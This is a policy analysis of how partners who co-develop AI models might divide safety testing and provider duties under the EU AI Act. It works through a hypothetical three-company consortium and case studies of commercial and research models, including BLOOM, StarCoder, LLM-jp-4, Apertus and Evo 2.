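If West uses only 3×10^24 FLOP, someone should still test the new version, but the guidelines don't specify who. Orrick infers that the original provider, North, remains responsible even though it didn't make the change. North would then have to update its documents and risk assessment for a model it may never have seen, and the Act doesn't require West to tell it anything.

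Orrick sees an exception when the modifier markets the model under its own name, based on the EU's general guide to product rules. This exception would cover most commercial versions, since West is unlikely to sell its insurance model under North's name. But the Commission's guidelines make a modifier a provider "only if" the change is significant, and a new name does not change the model's abilities. Both readings are plausible, so North and West might each believe the other is responsible.

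The partners' agreement can state who tests each version. Orrick suggests that providers require modifiers to report changes promptly, supply documents, allow audits and reimburse any fines they cause. It also suggests stating that anyone who releases a version under their own name becomes its provider. The Commission could disagree, but West would at least know that the partners expect it to test.

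Such conditions can make the provider of an open-source model lose its exemption from some paperwork, unless they are proportionate safety terms. This doesn't affect North, because models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption.

### The case for regulating those who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies. Lawmakers could put duties on the developers who modify models, require the original developers to guard against dangerous modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and clearer liability law.

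The case for placing duties directly on modifiers is that they can undo the original developer's safety work, deliberately or by accident. The original developer can't predict every change, and a regulator with no power over modifiers couldn't intervene when the original safeguards fail. The case against is that modifiers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world, so one set of rules would suit few of them and burden the smallest most. Many also know too little about the underlying model to test it well.

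Duties on original developers are easier to enforce because these companies are fewer and have more resources. But they might respond by forbidding harmless modifications. Voluntary guidance avoids that problem but may achieve too little. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, some requirements for original developers, and narrow duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

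The objections to direct duties are much weaker for co-developers. There are only three partners in the example, a regulator can easily find them, and they know far more about the base than a stranger would. The alternative is also less effective, because North can restrict what West does to a copy of the weights on West's own machines only by contract. A legal duty to test its own versions seems justified for an organisation that helped train the base and kept the weights, even for modifications well below one third. This duty could be modest, with a short safeguard test after any training and fuller tests after training on a dangerous subject.

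### What commercial partners have disclosed

#### Mistral NeMo and its descendants

NVIDIA and the French developer Mistral AI released Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, in 2024. The overview in *Mistral-NeMo-12B-Base*, NVIDIA's model card (a short public description of a model), states that the two companies trained the model jointly and compares its performance with that of similar models, but doesn't mention who tested its safety. Mistral's card warns that the base model has no moderation mechanisms. The model's name includes both companies' brands, and its licence lets anyone modify the weights.

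NVIDIA then made a smaller version by itself, removing parts of the network (pruning) and training the remainder on 380 billion tokens to imitate the original. NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B-Base* names NVIDIA alone as the developer, although the title still includes Mistral's name.

From those figures, the further training took about 1.8×10^22 FLOP (6 × 8 billion parameters × 380 billion tokens), not counting the work of running the original model as a teacher. An outsider who didn't know the original's compute would compare this with the substitute threshold of 3.3×10^22 and conclude that the change was too small to make the modifier a new provider. But NVIDIA cut the network by about a third and retrained it, so the original's safety results can't be assumed to hold for the new version. The case is only an illustration, because the model predates the EU's rules and NVIDIA had helped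 train the base.

A model's name can also suggest that a company accepts more joint responsibility than it does. Nemotron is NVIDIA's brand, but NVIDIA's *Mistral-Nemotron Overview* says that Mistral produced the model and NVIDIA optimised it, and that the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA". A customer who found a flaw would have to read the overview to learn which company to contact.

#### The Nemotron Coalition

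The Nemotron Coalition is a larger attempt at joint development, in which NVIDIA and Mistral develop the base model and the other members help with post-training. In March, NVIDIA (2026) named Black Forest Labs, LangChain, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab as founding members, along with Cursor, Mistral and Perplexity. NVIDIA planned to train the base model on its own cloud service, publish it and use it as the basis for the Nemotron 4 family.

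LangChain's chief executive, discussing AI agents and their use of tools, promised that the company would "rigorously evaluate" the models' capabilities. Reflection's chief executive spoke of building "open and safe models". The announcement doesn't assign safety testing to anyone. The members may have settled this privately, but their agreement isn't public.

Nemotron 4 wasn't available as of early December 2026. On 1 December NVIDIA announced that the first model, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, built with the coalition's data and expertise. IT之家's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026) reports that two others, Ultra and Lightning, are to follow, and names the security companies ReversingLabs and Veracode as new coalition members. Both could contribute to cybersecurity tests. The finished model's card will be the first real opportunity to see who ran which tests.

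NVIDIA's framework for assessing the risks of frontier AI took effect in August 2025. NVIDIA said in it that it wasn't developing frontier models at the time but could apply the framework to its other advanced models. Seven months later, it announced a coalition to build "frontier-level" models. NVIDIA promised to update the framework regularly, and a joint project would be a good reason to add a rule about partners.

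The company has also released Model Risk Bench, a collection of tests with contributions from Microsoft, Hugging Face and others. It helps businesses measure the risks of a model they deploy or train further, so it is useful for derived versions if the businesses run the tests.

#### Apple's models and Gemini

In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in which the next generation of Apple's foundation models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Google trained the base model, and Apple puts its name on the models built from it. In a short joint statement, the companies promised that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and its private cloud. The statement covered privacy but not how they would divide safety testing.

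Under EU law, who counts as the provider could depend on details the statement left out. If Google developed a model for Apple to release as its own, Apple would be the provider, like any client that commissions a model. If Apple trained an existing Gemini model further, the one-third rule would apply, and outsiders would need both companies' compute figures to work out the result. In either case, Apple could learn little from Google's tests of Gemini about which requests a model would refuse after Apple retrained it.

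### Retesting a derived version

North, South and West can't afford to repeat the full test for every version. If each released four versions a year and ran the €4 million test on every one, the total would be €48 million a year. They need a rule for deciding which earlier results still hold for a new version.

Bad test results for the shared model usually apply to the partners' versions too. If the shared model could help with a dangerous virus once testers had removed its refusals, West should assume that its insurance version can too. Good results carry over much less reliably. South can't predict its laboratory version's virology score from a low score for the base, and a day's training may be enough to lower a refusal rate of 98%.

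If the partners test the base after training it further, some good results can also apply to the versions they make from it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, it trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Even these copies scored lower than o3, an existing OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk level. North could have the outside evaluator train the shared model on, say, a billion tokens of virology text and test the result. If that version still passed, a partner that used less training on less hazardous text could skip the full biology test. South would still need the full test if its data was more specialised than the evaluator's.

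The search of the original training data also remains valid, because that data hasn't changed. The partner only has to search what it added. For the rest, the partners could agree on a table like this:

| Change | Results that carry over | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| New filters or standing instructions, same weights | Capability tests done without filters | Safeguard tests of the new combination |
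| Compression or pruning | Search of the training data | Reference test; safeguard tests; capability tests if the reference scores differ |
| Short training on harmless text | Search of the original data; capability tests, if the base passed after heavier training | Search of the new data; refusal and safeguard tests; light capability tests |
| Training on a dangerous subject | Search of the original data | Full capability test in that subject; light tests in others; all safeguard tests |
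| New tools, such as access to a computer | Tests of knowledge alone | Tests of cyberattacks and loss of control with the tools |
| More than a third of the original compute | Search of the original data | Everything |

The partner that makes the version should pay for these tests and be responsible for them. A different partner or the outside evaluator should check a sample, as with the shared model. As lead tester, North decides which row applies if the partners disagree. Otherwise West could describe a set of hospital records as harmless text and skip a necessary test.

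Safeguard tests should compare a partner's version with the base model on the same requests. Suppose the base model answered 10 of 500 dangerous requests and the version made by one partner, West, answers 35. The rate has risen from 2% to 7%, and the margin of error on the difference is under 3 percentage points, so West's further training has probably weakened the refusals. West should repair them and run the test again with new requests.

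The tests should also include legitimate requests, since otherwise a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) pairs each dangerous request with a similar one that the model should answer. In one pair, an analyst asks for a summary of public reports on an accident at a chemical plant, and then asks how to cause one. If West's repaired version refuses both, its customers will soon look for a way to switch the refusals off.

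#### Reporting a flaw in the base

Suppose in December South finds that its laboratory version explains how to modify a virus when the request is part of a fictional story. South can't tell from its own version whether its training caused the flaw or the shared model already had it. The agreement's 24-hour reporting rule should therefore also cover derived versions. South should tell North and the outside evaluator at the same time, so the warning doesn't depend on one person at North.

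North then tries the same prompts on the frozen copy of the shared model, which it must keep for this purpose. If the shared model answers too, West's version probably has the same flaw, and North should warn West that day. If the shared model refuses, South's training is the likely cause. North should still tell West, which may be planning similar training, but this is less urgent.

North needs a register of derived versions so that it knows whom to warn. Each entry should list the version's checksum, the model it came from, the general type of data added, the compute used and the tests completed. The register should leave out prices and launch dates, which competitors shouldn't exchange. A partner that leaves the project but keeps the weights should stay on the register and still receive warnings.

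Correcting the shared model doesn't correct existing versions made from it. West would have to retrain its version from the corrected base, or apply the same correction to its existing version, and then retest. Until then, it could block the known prompts with a filter, as long as it ran the model on its own servers. If South had already published its version's weights, it could only post a warning and a corrected copy where people had downloaded the original, and hope they replaced it.

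## What research consortia have done

Research consortia publish far more than commercial partners, who disclose little about how they divide safety testing. The published material includes the consortia's data rules, test scores and sometimes the test questions, so outsiders can check who took part in a project, which safety tests the partners reported and whether anyone clearly had the power to stop the release.

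### BigScience and BLOOM

BigScience was an open research collaboration that released the language model BLOOM in 2022. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, trace the project to a French public grant of time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, founded it with French language-technology researchers. More than 1,200 people registered, and hundreds contributed directly to something it published.

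The participants formed 30 working groups, whose chairs each organised one part of the project. They also wrote an ethical charter that emphasised inclusivity, openness and responsibility. They drew up a licence, based partly on that charter, with 13 restrictions on how people may use BLOOM. The licence also covers models derived from BLOOM, for instance by fine-tuning.

The evaluations of BLOOM mostly measured ability at tasks such as translating, summarising and writing code, but one measured bias. The testers gave BLOOM pairs of sentences that differed only in the social group they described, such as "Women can't drive" and "Men can't drive", and asked it to pick the more likely or realistic one. A model with no preference for stereotypes should score about 50%. BLOOM scored 49.8% in English and 50.6% in French. Le Scao and colleagues thought this suggested limited bias but called the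 study preliminary.

The result is weak evidence because random guessing would also score about 50%. BLOOM's average scores on several other language tasks were close to chance. None of the reported evaluations tested dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking.

It is also hard to tell who could have stopped the release. Le Scao and colleagues describe how BigScience organised its work and published the model, but name no group with the power to withhold it. The project's stated goal was to release a large language model publicly, so anyone who objected at the end would have been arguing against the purpose of the whole collaboration, and no working group had the job of making that argument.

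### BigCode and StarCoder

Hugging Face led its next large collaboration, BigCode, jointly with the software company ServiceNow. In May 2023 BigCode released StarCoder, a model that writes computer code. By then the project had 675 participants, but its leadership was much clearer than BigScience's. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) describes a research collaboration agreement between the two companies and a steering committee led by one person from each. If a working group couldn't settle a question, the committee could do so as a last resort.

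The committee could presumably have held StarCoder back, and so could Hugging Face, since it trained the model on its own cluster and hosted it for download. But the governance card has no rule for stopping a release and no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the two leaders.

The rules on training data are much more precise. BigCode used only permissively licensed code in its dataset, The Stack, and built a tool called "Am I in The Stack" that let programmers look up their own work and ask BigCode to remove it. Forty-four people had opted out by the time the team prepared StarCoder's data. Hughes and colleagues admit that the opt-out process can miss copies of the same code in other people's repositories.

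BigCode also tried to remove names, passwords and other private information. It hired 1,399 people to mark such items in 12,000 samples of code, at a cost of $39,000, and trained a detector on their work. The detector reached an F1 score of 90%. F1 combines the share of private items the detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct.

The card has no comparable figure for dangerous code. Hughes and colleagues recognise that a code model might help people write malware or recommend insecure programs. They describe a licence that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who shares a modified model to pass on similar restrictions. The licence gives BigCode a legal claim against some people who misuse StarCoder, but it doesn't show how well the model can write malware. The card is BigCode's main public account of how it governed the project, and it includes no test of this,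 though BigCode may have tested it elsewhere.

### LLM-jp

Japan's LLM-jp began in May 2023 as a study group of about 30 language-technology researchers. A year later it had more than 1,500 participants from universities and companies, and it had set up a working group on safety, according to *LLM-jp* (2024).

The consortium made its own safety dataset, AnswerCarefully, of sensitive questions in Japanese with suitable answers. *AnswerCarefully* (2025) credits the first version partly to a centre of the research institute RIKEN, with help from the company Citadel AI. A research centre at the National Institute of Informatics did most of the work on the second version, so a critic of the questions would know which organisations to contact.

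LLM-jp's data rules have become strict. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which covers the consortium's newest models, with 8.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, describes five levels of permission for datasets. The consortium may republish data at the most permissive level, may train only internal models on data at the second most restrictive level, and may not train on data at the most restrictive level.

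The consortium also rejects data that others made with models such as GPT, Claude or Llama, because those models' terms might restrict what it can release. It rejected one popular collection of educational web pages because the collection's creators had used Llama to label a sample of pages. LLM-jp rebuilt the collection with a different model, sorting 24.5 billion documents on 128 chips over a day and a half.

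The safety test in the same report has 336 questions. Another AI model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers from 1 to 5:

| Model | Average safety score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 |
| LLM-jp-4, 32 billion parameters | 3.70 |
| LLM-jp-4, 8.6 billion parameters | 3.69 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.55 |

LLM-jp-4 did slightly better than OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, but it had an advantage because the consortium had trained it on other questions from the same dataset. The consortium properly kept the training and test questions separate, but the model had still learned what kind of answer scores well on the test.

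An average also doesn't show how bad the worst answers were. A score of 3.70 could mean that nearly every answer was mediocre, or that two thirds of the answers scored 5 and the other third, about 109 answers, scored 1. Liu and colleagues compare the average with other models' averages but give no pass mark, so a reader can't tell what score would have delayed the release.

### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the most thoroughly tested of these language models, judging by the published evidence. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich developed it with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) also lists contributors from other Swiss universities and advisers from the law firm Vischer.

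Because anyone with the weights can train away the model's refusals, the consortium relied partly on filtering the training data and didn't try to make the refusals resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get past them). In its view, whoever deploys the model has to add filters to deal with jailbreaks. This division of labour is coherent, but it depends on every deployer adding those filters.

#### The benchmark results

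The team ran several safety benchmarks. HarmBench, the most relevant to dangerous uses, contains requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, cybercrime and other harms, some stated plainly and others written as jailbreaks. A lower score is better.

| Model | All requests | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 22 billion parameters | 8.0 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
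| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 10.6 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 22.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Apertus, 70 billion | 31.9 | 10.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 38.8 | 24.7 | 41.6 |

Apertus was fairly reliable at refusing harmful requests that were stated plainly but much less reliable against jailbreaks, as one would expect from the team's approach. The benchmark measures whether a model answers such requests but doesn't test whether the answers would work, so a model could score badly for describing a bomb that would not explode.

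Language is another limit. Apertus learned from text in 1,811 languages, but the broadest safety benchmark covered 12, a gap Hernández-Cano and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that automated graders aren't always reliable outside English. A common moderation tool didn't flag a violent threat in Portuguese, but gave the English translation a much higher score for violence.

#### Testing for weapons knowledge

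The team also tested by hand whether Apertus could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The testers used a jailbroken version to rule out refusals.

The testers first asked the model for instructions for making such weapons at home. It named some worrying ingredients, but its instructions were fragmentary and no more useful than sources people can find quickly. The testers then gave it procedures that experts know to be dangerous and asked what the result would be. In every language they tried, the model gave general safety warnings but failed to recognise that the procedure might produce a weapon. The testers judged the risk "sufficiently mitigated".

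This test comes much closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than anything the other language consortia reported. But the account doesn't include the number of questions, the testers' expertise or a pass mark. The published examples cover medical myths and private individuals but not weapons. Keeping dangerous questions from the public is reasonable, but the team could have had an outside evaluator repeat the test. The test also concentrated on homemade weapons, so it provides little evidence about whether the model could help a trained virologist.

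The team also asked about other risks, including military tactics and disinformation. It found that Apertus was less reliable at rejecting false medical claims in less widely used languages. It decided this shouldn't block the release, mainly because other open models did much worse. That is a weak standard, since it makes a flaw acceptable if enough competitors have it. Overall, the team found nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release".

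#### Testers and decision-makers

The report's list of contributions names 19 people under "Evaluations". Ten of them are also listed under pre-training or post-training, so more than half the evaluators knew the model well from helping to make it, but were not independent of it.

The remark about delay implies that someone could have postponed the release. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name three project leads, and EPFL's *Apertus* mentions a steering committee of the Swiss AI Initiative, the wider programme behind the model. But the safety results are reported without the name of the person or body that accepted them, or an explanation of what finding would have been bad enough to postpone the release.

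### OpenEuroLLM and Evo 2

OpenEuroLLM has many European partners and one coordinator. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists it as a series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe. EuroLLM, in the table above, is a separate project. Under the EU's usual rule, OpenEuroLLM's coordinator would be the provider of any model the consortium placed on the market.

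The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, developed Evo 2 with NVIDIA and several universities and trained it on DNA instead of ordinary text. Scientists can use it to predict the effects of mutations or to generate new sequences. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, from the training data. For Evo 2, unlike the language models, the choice of training data was therefore also the main safeguard against a dangerous ability.

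Other researchers have since tested Evo 2 on viruses. *ViroBench* (2026) includes a task in which models generate viral genes. On short genes, the largest version of Evo 2 had a match score of 27.3, compared with 26.3 for a version of its predecessor, Evo 1. If these are percentages of matching DNA letters, both models did little better than chance, because random guessing among four letters would score 25. A low score is consistent with the developers' aim, though generating a gene letter by letter is hard for any model.

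Evo 2's weights are public, so someone could train it on the viruses missing from its original training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to test for this, using a 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 as its main example. The evaluators train the model on some viral sequences and check whether it also improves on others. They then compare its predictions about mutations before and after the training. Finally, they look inside the network for information about virulence, the severity of the disease a virus causes, because a model may contain information that its ordinary output doesn't reveal.

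A consortium that relies on filtered data needs tests like these because otherwise it knows only that the released model is bad at the subject, not how much work it would take to make the model good at it.

### How the language and code models compare

| | BLOOM (2022) | StarCoder (2023) | Apertus (2025) | LLM-jp-4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main partners | Hugging Face, French researchers, volunteers | Hugging Face, ServiceNow, volunteers | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | Japanese universities, institutes and companies |
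| Leadership | Chairs of 30 working groups | Steering committee with two leaders | Three project leads | Consortium with working groups |
| Most detailed rules | Licence with 13 restrictions | Opt-out and removal of private data | Opt-out, private data and memorisation | Five levels of permission for data |
| Safety tests reported | Bias | None in the governance card | Refusals, bias, toxicity, weapons knowledge | 336 sensitive questions |
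| Testers | Project members | None named | Project members | The consortium, with an AI grader |
| Who could stop the release | No group named | Steering committee, though without a release rule | Nobody named with the test results | Nobody named with the test results |

None of the language or code projects reported that an outside evaluator had tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, and none published a result that would have stopped the release. But all of them wrote down what training data they would accept or what users were allowed to do with the model.

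### Why the data rules are more detailed

These projects clearly governed data rights and licences in more detail than tests of dangerous abilities. BigCode is the most obvious example. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a later paper by some BigCode participants, lists consent, privacy and model release as the subjects of the governance card's section on data and models, but doesn't list testing as a separate subject.

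Apertus is a partial exception because of its weapons tests, but its data work was much more extensive. To respect site owners' wishes, the team removed data from websites that had blocked AI companies' crawlers, including copies of those sites going back to 2013. This cut its main English dataset by about 8%, from 4.9 trillion tokens to 4.5 trillion.

This pattern exists partly because people outside a project ask for data rules, while few press for tests for weapons-related risks. A programmer can object to the use of their code, and a company can refuse to build on a model with unclear rights. Both can identify the problem before anyone trains the model.

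The EU requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, but requires safety evaluations only for models with systemic risk. The Swiss AI Initiative describes Apertus as "built to meet EU AI Act requirements" because it respects opt-outs, removes personal information and prevents memorisation, all of which concern data. This fairly describes the duties for a model below the systemic-risk threshold, but a reader could easily mistake it for a claim that the model has passed a safety test.

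*Apertus v1.5* (2026), by AIAL, an outside research group that studies AI accountability, evaluates the training-data summary for the newer version of the model. The group gave the summary 87 out of 100 for transparency, but gave its general information only 48 for clarity. A safety evaluation would have been much harder for outsiders, since it needs computing power and expertise as well as a copy of the document.

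Members' skills probably matter as well. BigScience attracted linguists, philosophers and lawyers along with computer scientists. Such a group can write a charter or a licence, but few language researchers can judge whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work.

Data rules can contribute to safety, because filtering can still give some protection after someone removes a model's refusals. But the Apertus filters removed opted-out data, personal information and toxic language, which is different from removing knowledge about weapons. A consortium with a good system for classifying its data could add a category for hazardous material with little extra work.

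### Whether the models were too weak to be dangerous

There is a good case that these projects didn't need dangerous-capability tests, because better models already existed. Apertus's developers made the training-compute estimate given for it below. The other estimates use the formula *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.

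| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Share of the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9×10^23 | 4% |
| StarCoderBase (2023) | 15.5 billion | 1 trillion | 9.3×10^22 | 1% |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7×10^24 | 67% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 11.8 trillion | 6.1×10^23 | 6% |

The argument is strongest for LLM-jp-4, which used a small fraction of the threshold and was released when the best models were far ahead. Its larger version scored 0.52 on a set of difficult science questions in English, while gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, scored 0.67. Someone looking for help with a weapon would have had little reason to choose LLM-jp-4.

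BLOOM was a large model for 2022, so its size gives the reply less support. With 176 billion parameters, it was as large as GPT-3. Of the four models that Le Scao and colleagues compared for energy use, only DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, was clearly larger. BLOOM's weak results on ordinary language tasks are a much better reason to think it harmless, but those results came from testing, so they also support the case for testing.

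A model can be less capable than the best available and still give people uncontrolled access to an ability for the first time. BigCode's StarCoder was behind the best models of 2023, but it equalled or beat code-cushman-001, the OpenAI code model BigCode had set out to match, on a range of benchmarks. OpenAI had offered code-cushman-001 only through its own service, where it could watch for abuse and cut off users. BigCode published StarCoder's weights.

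Federico Magnolfi, an engineer at the Swiss firm Artificialy, estimated that Apertus was also about two years behind the best American models at its launch, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leads, has said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models", as EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports.

A model that is behind overall may still lead in one area and pose risks there that a general comparison with the best American models would miss. Apertus, for example, translated between German and Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, better than Llama 3.3 did. Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw that the same skill could help someone write propaganda in a language that other models handle badly, so they tested for that risk. Existing detectors still identified the model's text as artificial.

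Specialised models are a further difficulty. Evo 2 can't hold a conversation, so most chatbot benchmarks don't apply to it, and ranking it among the most capable language models would be meaningless. The relevant measure is how good it is at biology.

The two-year gap is also weak evidence that future releases will be safe. A consortium that stays two years behind will release a model in 2028 that is about as capable as the best model of 2026. If that level of ability is dangerous in 2026, it may still be dangerous in 2028 unless defences have improved.

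Apertus could cross the EU threshold sooner than that. Version 1.5 continues the original's training, adding 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B* model card. At the same compute per token, the total comes to about 7.6×10^24 FLOP. About 5 trillion more tokens would take it past 10^25 and into the systemic-risk class. The partners have promised regular updates, so before planning the next one, they would be wise to decide who would do the required tests.

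On balance, the release of BLOOM and LLM-jp-4 without a weapons test is no cause for alarm, for the reasons given in the reply. But those reasons don't justify leaving the test out of a consortium's rules entirely, because the Apertus team showed that a group of universities can do at least a basic one.

### Who answers for a released model

Consortium members have written more about their users' responsibilities than about how to divide responsibility among themselves. BigScience and BigCode set out their expectations of users in licences. LLM-jp chose an ordinary open-source licence without restrictions on use. Liu and colleagues argue that people who want to misuse a model may ignore its licence, while honest users have to work out what a vague prohibition means. They still expect users to consider the risks and check that the model suits their purpose, but they treat this as a social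 and ethical responsibility rather than a legal one.

Both approaches leave the user to discover what the model can do. A hospital that wants to use LLM-jp-4 for medical questions can test its answers. It is much less likely to test whether the model can help someone make a chemical weapon, because that is unrelated to its work. The consortium is in a better position to run that test, and only has to do it once for all its users.

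The Apertus team similarly recommends "additional testing" before anyone deploys its model. The organisation Current AI built a chatbot on Apertus, and Petersen, in *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, explains that EPFL doesn't operate the chatbot or manage its deployment or user data. This distinction between the maker of a model and the maker of a product is reasonable, and it resembles how the engineers in Widder and Nafus's interviews described their own work. If the chatbot gave a user dangerous advice, however, EPFL and Current AI would both need to know whether the fault came from the model or from Current AI's changes.

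Responsibility for the model itself is less clear. ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released Apertus 1.5 together on 24 July 2026, as CSCS (2026) announced. AIAL lists the provider as the Swiss AI Initiative, a collaboration between institutions, so an outsider can't tell from the name which of them would run a missing test or pay a fine. AIAL also gives 14 July as the publication date, ten days before the announcement. If the model was already available then, any pre-release tests had to be finished by that date.

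Openness makes up for some of this. The Apertus team published the training code, intermediate checkpoints and the means to reconstruct the data, so evaluators don't need permission to investigate when the model acquired an ability. The team also set up a public page where users can report harmful answers. But these reports arrive after people have downloaded the weights, so the team can correct only the next version.
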